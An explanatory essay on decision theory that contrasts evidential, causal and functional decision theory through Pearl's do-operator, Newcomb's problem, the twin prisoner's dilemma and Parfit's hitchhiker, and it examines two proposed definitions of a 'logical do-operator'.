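# The logical do-operator: how functional decision theory defines intervention on logical facts

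## Background: conditioning, intervening and two decision theories

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposes functional decision theory (FDT), a theory of rational choice, as a rival to two older theories, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). Under FDT, an agent treats its decision as the output of an algorithm, a fixed mathematical function that takes in beliefs and goals and returns an act, and asks which output would have the best results. But what a given algorithm outputs on a given input is a logical fact, settled by logic and mathematics alone, like the value of 17 × 23. An agent with two options must therefore suppose, for at least one of them, that a logical fact is different from what it actually is, and then work out what else would be different.

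*Operationalizing FDT* (Hebbar, 2026) calls the operation that intervenes on logical facts the "logical do-operator". It is named by analogy with CDT's do-operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for reasoning about physical causes. The logical version borrows parts of Pearl's operator, and much of the debate about it concerns which parts to borrow.

### Expected utility and the hypothetical act

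Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. The agent assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number for how much it values that outcome. An option's expected utility is the average of these utilities, weighted by the probability of each outcome. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, as decision theorists usually assume in their examples, a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing otherwise has an expected utility of 50.

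EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend the option with the highest expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares, who adapt an older formula of Allan Gibbard and William Harper, write the expected utility of an act *a* in a way that shows where the theories part:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and U(o) is the utility of each. *x* is what the agent has observed so far. P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of outcome *o* in the hypothetical scenario where the agent, having observed *x*, does *a*. All sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about how to construct the hypothetical, which the hooked arrow represents. James Joyce, a philosopher in the causal camp, made the same point about the older pair of theories, which he said share one account of how to value prospects but differ over the standpoint from which an agent should judge its acts.

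One can think of each hypothetical as an altered copy of the agent's model of the world. The agent makes one copy for each option, computes the expected utility in each and chooses the option with the highest. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the copies to notes on scratch paper. The agent need not believe that any copy describes a real alternative world, which will matter when some copies contain false mathematics.

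In EDT, the agent makes its copies by conditioning. Conditioning on a variable having a certain value means updating all one's probabilities as one would on learning that it has that value, so P(a ↪ o; x) becomes the ordinary conditional probability P(o | x, a). *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) traces the method to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. An EDT agent picks the action it would be happiest to learn it had taken.

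Yudkowsky and Soares use a small example to show why critics worry about conditioning on an act. Someone can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. A sensible person who takes the $1 probably has a good reason; perhaps a stranger nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. Her prospects therefore look good conditional on her taking the $1. But if she just took the $1 instead of the $100, she would be $99 poorer. Soares and Fallenstein attribute the problem to the conditional distribution, which includes information about what could have led the agent to the act. That information is irrelevant to what the act would lead to. They also note that probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined, so an agent that is certain it will not do something cannot evaluate doing it.

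The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes CDT as letting the probabilities depend on the option only through what the option causes. The agent supposes that the act is done, lets the act's effects change, and holds everything else fixed. Philosophers have expressed this idea in several ways. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses Pearl's version, which requires a model of what causes what. Yudkowsky and Soares also use Pearl's version, which they chose because it is easy to formalise.

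### Causal graphs and Pearl's do-operator

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that run from cause to effect, together with a probability distribution that fits the diagram. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 2013) gives an example in which the season influences whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler each influence whether the pavement is wet, and wetness influences whether it is slippery. No arrow runs directly from the season to slipperiness, because the season affects slipperiness only through the other variables.

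If a path of arrows leads from one variable to another, the first is upstream of the second and the second is downstream of the first. The season is upstream of every other variable in this graph, the pavement is downstream of the sprinkler, and rain and the sprinkler are neither upstream nor downstream of each other. No path may lead back to its starting point, since nothing can cause itself.

The graph also fixes how to compute probabilities. Each variable needs only its chances given its immediate causes, and multiplying these together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

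P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

Suppose the season is dry or rainy with equal probability. Rain falls on 10% of days in the dry season and 60% in the rainy one. A timer runs the sprinkler on 80% of dry-season days and 20% of rainy-season days. The pavement is wet whenever it rains or the sprinkler is on.

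A passer-by who does not know the season sees that the sprinkler is off, which is evidence about the season. The probability that the sprinkler is off is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 together with the dry season and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 together with the rainy season, so the chance that it is the dry season falls from 50% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%. The chance of rain rises to 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 50%. Only rain can wet the pavement when the sprinkler is off, so the chance of a wet pavement is also 50%.

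Suppose instead that the passer-by reaches over the fence and turns the sprinkler off. Pearl's do-operator gives the consequences in three steps, which Shalizi (2015), in *Graphical Causal Models*, sets out for the general case:

1. Remove every arrow that points into the variable. Here that means the arrow from the season to the sprinkler, because the timer no longer controls it.
2. Fix the variable at the chosen value, "off".
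3. Recompute the other variables from the arrows that remain.

In the product above, the factor P(sprinkler | season) disappears, and "off" replaces the sprinkler variable wherever it still appears. Nothing else changes. The chance of a dry season is still 50%, so the chance of rain is still 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 35%, and the chance of a wet pavement is now also 35%.

| Chance of | Before any news | After seeing the sprinkler off | After switching it off |
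|---|---|---|---|
| Dry season | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Rain | 35% | 50% | 35% |
| Wet pavement | 75% | 50% | 35% |

The last row is the one a decision maker cares about. With the sprinkler on, the pavement is certain to be wet. Switching it off lowers the chance to 35%, but a passer-by who evaluated this act by conditioning would expect 50%. They would undervalue the act by counting against it the rainy weather that usually goes with the sprinkler being off. *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (2025) gives the same contrast with clouds in place of the season. Finding the sprinkler off makes cloud and rain more likely, but turning it off by hand does not.

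The discrepancy arises entirely because the season affects both the sprinkler and the rain. If the passer-by already knows that it is the dry season, the chance of rain is 10% whether she sees the sprinkler off or turns it off herself. Conditioning is an unreliable guide to action when the agent has not observed a confounder, which is something that influences both the act and the outcome.

Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, treats observing and intervening as two kinds of conditioning. He writes P(y | X = x) for observing that *X* = *x* and P(y | do(X = x)) for deliberately holding *X* at *x*. Shalizi explains that the first selects part of the existing population, while the second produces a new population. In his example, people who frequently brush their teeth have less heart disease, perhaps because brushing prevents gum disease and the inflammation it causes. But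 health-conscious people brush more, exercise more and watch what they eat, so the rate of heart disease among those who happen to brush differs from the rate if everyone were made to brush.

The do-operator needs the graph as well as the probabilities, because the graph can contain information that the probabilities lack. In *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models*, Yudkowsky imagines a place where 10% of years have an earthquake, 20% have a recession and 8% have both. Earthquakes might cause recessions 80% of the time, or recessions might cause earthquakes 40% of the time. Survey data on those two variables can't show which is true, and in either case someone who merely learns of a recession should put the chance of an earthquake at 40%. But if someone engineers a recession, the chance of an earthquake depends on which causes which. If earthquakes cause recessions, it stays at 10%, because setting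 the recession removes the arrow into it. If recessions cause earthquakes, it becomes 40%. Using a do-operator therefore requires another source of information about the direction of the arrows. For physical causes, the order of events in time and the possibility of experiment both help.

A CDT agent applies the operator to its own act, which is represented in the graph by a variable called the action node. For each option, the agent removes the arrows into that node, which Hebbar calls cutting the incoming connections, and then conditions on the node having the relevant value. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the CDT agent maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x), where E is expectation and V is the utility of the outcome. The agent intervenes on what it does and conditions, in the ordinary way, on what it has seen. The EDT formula replaces do(ACT = a) with ACT = a.

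### Newcomb's problem

In most decisions, EDT and CDT give the same advice despite this difference. If everything correlated with the act is an effect of the act, cutting the arrows into the action node removes no relevant information. Horwich (2022), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argues that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle which theory is right. The theories can disagree only when something valuable is correlated with an act but not caused by it. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

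An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor who is right 99% of the time forecast the agent's choice and put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she expected the agent to one-box. The contents of the boxes will not change now.

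| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent conditions on each act in turn. Given that it one-boxes, the predictor very probably foresaw this, so box B is full with probability 0.99. Given that it two-boxes, that probability is 0.01.

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

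So the EDT agent takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 for the first figure in their treatment of EDT, but give the correct $990,000 in their treatment of FDT.) The agent would also take one box with a much less accurate predictor. If the predictor is right with probability *q* whichever way the agent chooses, one-boxing has the higher conditional expectation whenever *q* exceeds 50.05%.

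CDT requires a causal graph. The agent's disposition, which the predictor has studied, influences both the agent's act and the prediction. The prediction determines what is in box B, and the act and the contents of box B together determine the payoff. No path of arrows leads from the act to the box. When a CDT agent intervenes on its act, it removes the arrow from disposition to act. The act was evidence about the box only through that arrow, so the probability that box B is full keeps its earlier value, *p*, for both options.

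- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing has an expected payoff exactly $1,000 higher than one-boxing for every value of *p*. An agent that expects a full box, with *p* at 0.99, compares $990,000 for one-boxing with $991,000 for two-boxing. One that expects an empty box, with *p* at 0.01, compares $10,000 with $11,000. A CDT agent that understands its own reasoning will expect an empty box, since it knows that it will two-box and that the predictor could foresee this. It takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000.

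This has the same causal structure as the sprinkler example, with the agent's disposition in place of the season. A perfect predictor would make the gap between seeing and setting as wide as possible. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof of the gap for the bare structure, in which a variable *U*, equal to 1 with probability *p*, fixes both *X* and *Y*, and no arrow joins *X* to *Y*. Seeing that *X* is 1 makes it certain that *Y* is 1, while setting *X* to 1 leaves the probability that *Y* is 1 at *p*. If *U* is the agent's disposition, *X* is one-boxing and *Y* is a full box, then EDT evaluates one-boxing using a probability of 1 that the box is full, and CDT uses *p*.

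Both sides have a good argument. The two-boxer appeals to dominance, because whatever is in box B, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, and nothing it does now can change what is in them. The one-boxer points out that one-boxers end up rich. Textbook rules for setting up a decision problem do not settle the dispute. Schwarz explains in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that the states in a decision table must be independent of the acts, and that in Newcomb's problem the answer depends on which kind of independence is meant, because the contents of box B are causally independent of the act but far from probabilistically independent of it.

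Joyce and other defenders of CDT reply to the point about riches that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that an agent should not be faulted for being in a situation that punishes good sense. Yudkowsky and Soares find this unconvincing because the predictor responds only to the choice she expects, not to how the agent reaches it. Any agent that predictably takes one box gets the million. That seems a fair answer to the charge that the game is rigged against one decision procedure, though it does not address the dominance argument.

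EDT's success here also depends on the agent's prior beliefs about itself. If an EDT agent starts out certain that it will two-box, one-boxing has probability zero, so the expected utility conditional on one-boxing is undefined and the agent two-boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Wolfgang Spohn for the general point that extreme priors can make an EDT agent do anything. CDT avoids this problem because it calculates that two-boxing yields $1,000 more whatever the agent expects itself to do. Partly for reasons like these, Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, regard both theories as facing counterexamples.

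However, CDT's answer depends on where in the graph the agent intervenes. A CDT agent will accept a chance to bind itself to one-boxing before the predictor makes her forecast. The binding is upstream of both the prediction and the contents of box B, so the agent compares $990,000 with $11,000. If the same agent, with the same beliefs about the predictor, instead chooses when it is in front of the boxes, it intervenes on the movement of its hand, which cannot affect what is in box B.

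But the predictor studied the agent's decision algorithm, not its hand. Before filling the box, she worked out what that algorithm would output when the agent faced two boxes, and the agent is running the same algorithm now as it deliberates. Suppose the agent puts the algorithm's output in the action node instead of the hand's movement. What else would change if that output changed?

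## Setting the output of a decision algorithm

If the algorithm's output were different, the agent's hand would move differently, and the predictor's forecast would change, along with the contents of box B. FDT therefore intervenes on the output. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this with the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between types and tokens, such as a word and each printing of it on a page. A CDT agent intervenes on a token, its own physical act, while an FDT agent intervenes on the type, which every run of the same algorithm shares.

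### Subjunctive dependence

Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the globe are both computing 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too, although no signal passes between them. A cosmic ray might have upset one of the circuits, but as long as both machines work properly, arithmetic guarantees that they agree. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function.

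Two calculators can agree without sharing any history. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of calculators on different sides of the universe, made by humans and aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. One might still attribute the agreement of two calculators on Earth to a common cause, since they owe their existence to many of the same historical events, but that explanation doesn't cover the distant pair.

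Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator there displays, she would have written something different had it displayed something different. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator is pink and one in Tokyo happens to be pink too, buying a green one for Paris would leave the one in Tokyo pink.

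A predictor can represent the agent's decision function with a mental model, notes or a computer simulation, without running the algorithm herself. Her forecast depends on the function so long as the representation is accurate. Errors weaken this dependence without removing it, just as an unreliable calculator's answer is still evidence about the sum. For each option, an FDT agent supposes that its decision function outputs that option, changes everything that subjunctively depends on the output, and holds the rest fixed.

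### From timeless to functional decision theory

The idea took shape on the online forum LessWrong, where Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* in 2009. The post puts the reader in the place of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code and a string of bits containing all its memories and sensory data, and must choose another string as its output. Dai's proposal became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

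Yudkowsky, who was already working on what he called timeless decision theory, replied to Dai with a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He condensed the theory to one sentence, that an agent should choose as though it controlled the logical output of the abstract computation it carries out. Yudkowsky (2010) then presented the theory in *Timeless Decision Theory* as an extension of causal networks that represents the decision maker as a computational process and allows for uncertainty about other processes correlated with that process.

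In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein credit Yudkowsky and Wolfgang Spohn with independently discovering that one should vary the logical output of the agent's algorithm instead of the physical output of its hardware. They sketch a graphical version of UDT in which the agent is given a graph with both causal and logical connections. The agent sets the node for its own algorithm to each available policy (a rule that assigns an act to each possible observation), follows the consequences through the graph, and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. Soares and Fallenstein consider the proposal underspecified because they do not know how to draw the logical connections or how a change at one node should spread to others.

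Levinstein and Soares describe FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* calls the whole family "logical decision theories".

### From a "true" operator to Pearl's do

FDT needs a model of the world that includes mathematics. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formalism, the agent's probability distribution *P* has variables for the outputs of functions as well as for physical events. One variable might stand for the value of 6288 + 1048, with most of its probability on 7336. Another, called OUTPUT here, stands for what FDT returns when given the agent's model and observations.

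Ideally, the agent would have an operator called "true", which takes any logical sentence and revises *P* to represent a scenario where that sentence holds. With such an operator, one could ask how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. (Both are famous unproved claims about prime numbers.) The agent could then choose the act *a* that maximises

E(V | true(OUTPUT = a))

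where *V* is again the utility of the outcome. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit that "it's not clear how to define a **true** operator". It would have to determine, for any sentence at all, which other mathematical truths would change along with it. Some proponents of FDT hope to condition on logical sentences instead, as an EDT agent conditions on acts, but nobody has a formal definition of conditional probability that works when the sentence is false.

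Yudkowsky and Soares settle for something less ambitious. CDT already assumes that the agent has a causal graph, so they let FDT assume a graph *G* whose arrows represent logical and mathematical dependence as well as physical causation. Given that graph, they can reuse Pearl's do-operator:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(OUTPUT = a))

OUTPUT now stands for the value of FDT(P, G, x). The corresponding quantity in CDT was E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x). FDT intervenes on OUTPUT instead of ACT, and it drops the condition OBS = x because the observations determine which output variable the agent intervenes on.

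This definition is exact only relative to a given graph. If *G* has an arrow from the algorithm's output to the predictor's forecast, the formula favours one-boxing, and without that arrow it favours two-boxing. The problem of defining "true" has therefore become the problem of knowing which arrows to draw. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that their equation has shakier philosophical foundations than CDT's, because Pearl showed how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment and nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence in general.

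The definition also looks circular, because FDT takes *P* as an input and *P* contains a variable for what FDT returns when given *P*. If a model held a complete copy of itself, that copy would seem to need another inside it, and so on without end. Programmers avoid a similar regress with quining, a technique for writing a program that prints its own source code. The program stores a quoted template of its text and instructions for inserting the quotation into the template, so it can rebuild the whole text. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 1938 theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which shows how to construct data structures that contain and manipulate accurate descriptions of themselves.

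An agent can have a variable for its output before it knows what the output is. Similarly, someone who hasn't yet multiplied 17 by 23 can refer to the product and consider what would follow if it were above 400. The agent sets OUTPUT to each option, compares the results and returns the option with the best result. This works even if the agent was already sure what it would choose. The do-operator replaces the variable's probabilities instead of conditioning on a value, so it can set OUTPUT to an option with probability zero.

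### Newcomb's problem

In an FDT agent's graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from OUTPUT to the agent's act and to the prediction. The rest of the graph is the same as the CDT agent's. Setting OUTPUT to "one-box" makes the agent take one box and gives box B a 0.99 chance of being full. Setting it to "two-box" lowers that chance to 0.01.

The expected payoffs are therefore $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so the agent takes one box. These are the same figures as EDT's, but they do not depend on what the agent expects itself to do. A CDT agent also calculates the same payoffs when it considers binding itself before the forecast.

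An FDT agent that can follow this argument will be almost certain that it is going to one-box, and so about 99% certain that box B is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is no reason to take both boxes, because to evaluate two-boxing, the agent must suppose that its algorithm outputs "two-box". Under that supposition, the predictor probably foresaw it and left the box empty. The agent's confidence in a full box depends on its output being "one-box", so it cannot keep that confidence while supposing a different output. The agent does not need to believe that signals travel into the past to reason this way.

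Yudkowsky and Soares use the same reasoning against the dominance argument for two-boxing, which changes the agent's act while holding the prediction fixed. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 as the answer to 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. They argue that every method of constructing hypotheticals has its own version of dominance, and that an FDT agent never takes an option that is dominated in FDT's version.

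If this is right, dominance is not a neutral test between the theories. It doesn't follow that FDT has the right hypotheticals. A defender of CDT can still insist that the agent should hold the contents of the box fixed because they are in fact fixed.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and its psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. They know that they reason the same way, but they cannot communicate, and neither choice causally affects the other. The agent's payoffs are as follows.

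| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice replacing the contents of box B. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. As before, a CDT agent expects $1,000 more from defecting, whatever it believes about its twin. Both twins reason this way, so both defect and each gets $1,000.

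An FDT agent's graph has a single OUTPUT node with arrows to its own act and its twin's. Setting the node to "cooperate" yields $1,000,000 and setting it to "defect" yields $1,000, so the agent cooperates. It does so for selfish reasons, since it does not count the twin's payoff. An EDT agent also cooperates, because its own cooperation would be evidence that its twin cooperates.

The players need not match perfectly. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, also recommend cooperating with an opponent who acts as the agent does 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and defecting is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000.

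A CDT agent can sometimes get the same result by committing in advance, if it does so early enough. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent that can rewrite its own code and is about to play against a copy of itself. Before the copying, a CDT agent will rewrite its code to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. After the copying, it will not, since each copy now treats the other's decision as independent of its own. The agent's preferences are the same in both cases, but its choice depends on whether it committed in time. In *Operationalizing FDT*, Hebbar argues that a commitment is not the true reason to cooperate, and that it is not sensible to defect because one failed to commit earlier.

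The argument extends to larger groups. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten agents who each decide whether to spend $1,000 on access to a voting booth. Each agent receives $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. CDT agents stay home unless they already expect the other nine to vote. If all ten agents follow FDT and know this about each other, each treats the decision as common to the group. Each then compares gaining $999,000 with gaining nothing, and votes.

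### The profitable button

Hebbar offers two further cases against CDT. In both, someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances, and each copy can press a green button or do nothing. In the "best-of-3 problem", the agent receives $1,000 if at least two copies press, and loses $1 for every copy that presses. In the "impossible penalty" variant, the reward is the same and pressing is free, but the agent loses $1 if exactly one copy presses.

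| Copies that press | Best-of-3 payoff | Impossible-penalty payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| One | −$1 | −$1 |
| Two | $998 | $1,000 |
| Three | $997 | $1,000 |

Only the rows for none and three can occur, because identical deterministic copies do the same thing. An FDT agent compares those two rows and presses, gaining $997 or $1,000.

A CDT agent intervenes on one copy and holds the other two fixed. In best-of-3, if neither of the others presses, pressing changes its payoff from $0 to −$1. If both press, it gets the reward anyway, and pressing reduces its payoff from $998 to $997. Pressing would increase its payoff only if exactly one of the others pressed, and the agent knows this cannot happen. It therefore doesn't press, whatever it believes about the other two copies, and gets $0.

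With the impossible penalty, a CDT agent that is certain the other two copies will press is indifferent, since it gets $1,000 either way. But if it has any doubt that they will, the $1 penalty leads it to do nothing. Hebbar describes it as scared of a logically impossible penalty. He admits that FDT also relies on impossible hypotheticals, though he finds its use of them more reasonable. In FDT's defense, I think the difference is principled, because FDT changes the output and keeps the copies alike, whereas CDT lets the copies differ even though the problem defines them as alike.

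Commenters on Hebbar's post questioned how much best-of-3 counts against CDT. One argued that if the agent can randomise freely and precisely, CDT can ratify the optimal policy, meaning an agent that expects all its copies to follow that policy has no causal reason to depart from it. Another tested this with a reward of $5 instead of $1,000. If every copy presses with probability *r*, the expected payoff peaks at about $2.16 when *r* is 0.8873, compared with $2 if every copy always presses.

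A single copy would then do equally well whether or not it presses. Pressing costs it $1 and wins the $5 only if exactly one of the other two presses, which has probability 2r(1 − r). At *r* = 0.8873 that probability is 20%, so the expected winnings are also $1. The commenter at first calculated that the copy would do better by never pressing, but someone else found an arithmetical error.

Randomisation therefore makes a good policy available to CDT but doesn't guarantee that a CDT agent will adopt it. Never pressing is also ratifiable, and the first commenter conceded that it is more robustly so, because an agent that expects the other copies not to press strictly prefers not to press either. Hebbar also pointed out that he had stipulated a deterministic agent. Another commenter noted that uncertainty about the copies can have a similar effect to randomisation. With the original $1,000 reward,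 a CDT agent will press if it sees more than a 0.1% chance that exactly one of the other two will. The case against CDT is strongest when the agent cannot randomise and is certain that its copies are identical.

### Mechanised causal graphs

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) restates all three theories in one type of diagram. A mechanised causal graph gives each ordinary variable an extra parent, its mechanism, which sets how the variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the decision rule has arrows to both the decision and the mechanism behind the prediction.

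An EDT agent conditions on the decision, a CDT agent intervenes on the decision, and an FDT agent intervenes on the decision rule. MacDermott and colleagues treat FDT as CDT with two changes: the agent chooses a rule instead of an act, and the graph represents logical instead of physical causation. (For simplicity they have FDT choose the whole rule, although Yudkowsky and Soares's formula chooses only its output for the agent's actual observations.)

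In the twin prisoner's dilemma, whether changing an agent's decision rule also changes its twin's depends on the notion of causation. A physical intervention could alter the program that one machine produces when it compiles the agent's source code. The twin's program would stay the same, because the shared source code is a common cause of both programs and the intervention comes after it. One could instead suppose that the source code compiles differently wherever it runs. The twin's rule would then change too, so the graph needs an arrow from the agent's rule to the twin's.

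| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Defect |
| CDT applied to the decision rule | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | Cooperate |

The third row makes Newcomb's problem weaker evidence for FDT. An agent can justify one-boxing without supposing that any logical fact is different, if it intervenes on its decision rule at a physical point that causally precedes the forecast. But in the twin prisoner's dilemma, no physical intervention on the agent's own rule affects the twin.

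MacDermott and colleagues find that FDT has an "epistemic problem". One could in principle learn what CDT needs to know by running a randomised trial that assigns acts to similar agents in a way no predictor could foresee. One could also randomise the agents' decision rules. No comparable experiment exists for logical variables, because nobody can make a given algorithm return a different output on the same input. People can often imagine the result of such a change, but MacDermott and colleagues see no way, even in principle, for an FDT agent to find out whether it has imagined correctly. They conclude that FDT needs something like a formal theory of logical causality.

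Hebbar takes up that problem too, but he first asks how his logical do-operator should work once an agent has a logical causal graph. Yudkowsky and Soares had simply reused Pearl's do. But an agent with a logical causal graph may already have observed something that depends on its own algorithm's output. This can't happen in a physical graph, where everything downstream of an act lies in the future. Hebbar therefore asks what the operator should do with the arrows into the action node and with what the agent has already seen.

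## Forgetting downstream observations: Parfit's hitchhiker

Hebbar uses Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, to show why the agent's observations matter. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops and offers it a ride to the city. In return, the agent must withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive and give it to her. She cannot enforce this, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and she drives off if she thinks the agent would not pay. Dying is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Suppose she takes the agent to the city. Should it now pay her?

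The driver has ordinary motives, unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky, in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, makes her a selfish reasoner with the skills of Paul Ekman, a psychologist who spent his career studying facial expressions. She doesn't want the trouble of chasing a debt, so she asks whether the agent can honestly say that it will pay. The agent's algorithm determines what it will do in the city, and the agent can't stop its face from revealing what it knows about this. A driver who is only fairly good at reading faces would pose the same problem for anyone who values a sizeable change in their chance of survival at more than $1,000.

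A CDT agent in the city refuses to pay, because nothing it does there can put it back in the desert. EDT recommended the same choices as FDT in Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma, but here it recommends refusing, as CDT does. An EDT agent can already see that it is in the city, so paying would be evidence only that it is $1,000 poorer. While still in the desert, both agents can foresee that they would refuse, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them to die. Either agent would bind itself to pay if it had any way to do so in the desert.

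An FDT agent seems able to do better, because the driver judges the output of the same algorithm that the agent runs in the city. But when the agent runs the algorithm there, it has already seen the result of her judgement.

### Two definitions of the logical do-operator

In Hebbar's graph for this problem, the action node is "Does my algorithm pay?", and "I am in town" is downstream of it. He gives rescue a value of 1,000 and the payment a cost of 1. An agent that sets the node to "yes" therefore expects 999, and one that sets it to "no" expects 0, because the driver would have left it behind. The second figure describes an agent in the desert, though, and this agent is in town. Whether it can use that figure depends on exactly what the logical do-operator does. *Operationalizing FDT* compares two definitions:

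1. Remove the arrows into the action node, then condition on the node having the chosen value.
2. Remove the arrows into the action node, forget the value of every node downstream of it, and only then condition on the chosen value.

These are equivalent for a CDT agent, because it has no downstream observations to forget. The passer-by at the sprinkler may have seen that the pavement is wet now, but switching the sprinkler off can only affect whether it is wet later.

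There may be exceptions even among physical causes. Someone with a trustworthy crystal ball could know the consequences of a choice before making it, and the two definitions would then give different results for CDT as well. Gallow (2022), in *Decision and foreknowledge*, argues that such cases pose no new problem for CDT, although some reveal problems in theories of what it is to suppose that something were otherwise. But Gallow notes that David Lewis thought them much harder for decision theory than Newcomb's problem, and that Hitchcock and Stern have proposed amendments to CDT that apply only when the agent has foreknowledge. People rarely, if ever, face such decisions, so a CDT agent can usually ignore the difference between the definitions.

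An FDT agent cannot assume that its decision has no effect on what it has already observed, because logical facts don't become true at a particular time. What the algorithm outputs when the agent is in town was already true when the driver looked at the agent's face, just as 17 × 23 was 391 before anyone multiplied the numbers. The output can therefore affect events that happen before the agent computes it. Here, the agent sees that it is in town, which is a consequence of the output, before it computes the output.

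"Forgetting" here is a step in a calculation. The agent still knows it is in town, and drops that observation only from the altered copies of its world model that it uses to compare its options. In those copies it keeps the arrows and what it knows about the driver's accuracy, since it needs both to calculate where each output would have left it. Hebbar asks how an agent can forget the value of a logical fact without also forgetting how that fact relates to others. That question is hard in general but causes little trouble here, because "I am in town" is an ordinary physical event and the graph supplies its probability.

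### Paying and refusing

Under the first definition, with Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, the agent sets its output to "pay", keeps the observation that it is in town, and loses $1,000. Then it sets its output to "refuse", again keeping the observation. A driver who is right 99% of the time gives a ride to one refuser in a hundred, and conditioning on being in town selects exactly those cases. The agent therefore imagines that the driver misjudged it and that it pays nothing, so it refuses.

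Under the second definition, the agent forgets that it is in town and recalculates its chance of being there from each output:

- Paying: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- Refusing: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000

| Output | Keeping "I am in town" | Forgetting it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$1,000 | −$10,990 |
| Refuse | $0 | −$990,000 |

The agent now pays, and would even if the driver were much less accurate. If she is right with probability *s*, paying is worth −$1,000s − $1,000,000(1 − s) and refusing is worth −$1,000,000s. Paying is better whenever *s* exceeds 1,000/1,999, or about 50.03%. An agent that uses the first definition refuses no matter how accurate the driver is, even if she is right 99.9999% of the time.

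Hebbar's case for the second definition therefore depends on wanting FDT to recommend paying without any earlier commitment, which requires the operator to forget downstream values. He allows that one could instead hold that an agent should pay only because it made a commitment, or because it is updateless, meaning that it chooses by what would have been best before it received some piece of information. The hitchhiker problem can't show whether the operator also needs to cut the arrows into the action node, because nothing upstream of the output affects the payoffs.

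A defender of CDT can point out that among agents who have reached the city, the refusers are $1,000 richer than the payers. Payers do better on average only if we also count the agents who never got there. The table's two columns differ in whether they include those agents, and an agent can't work out which column to use by doing more arithmetic.

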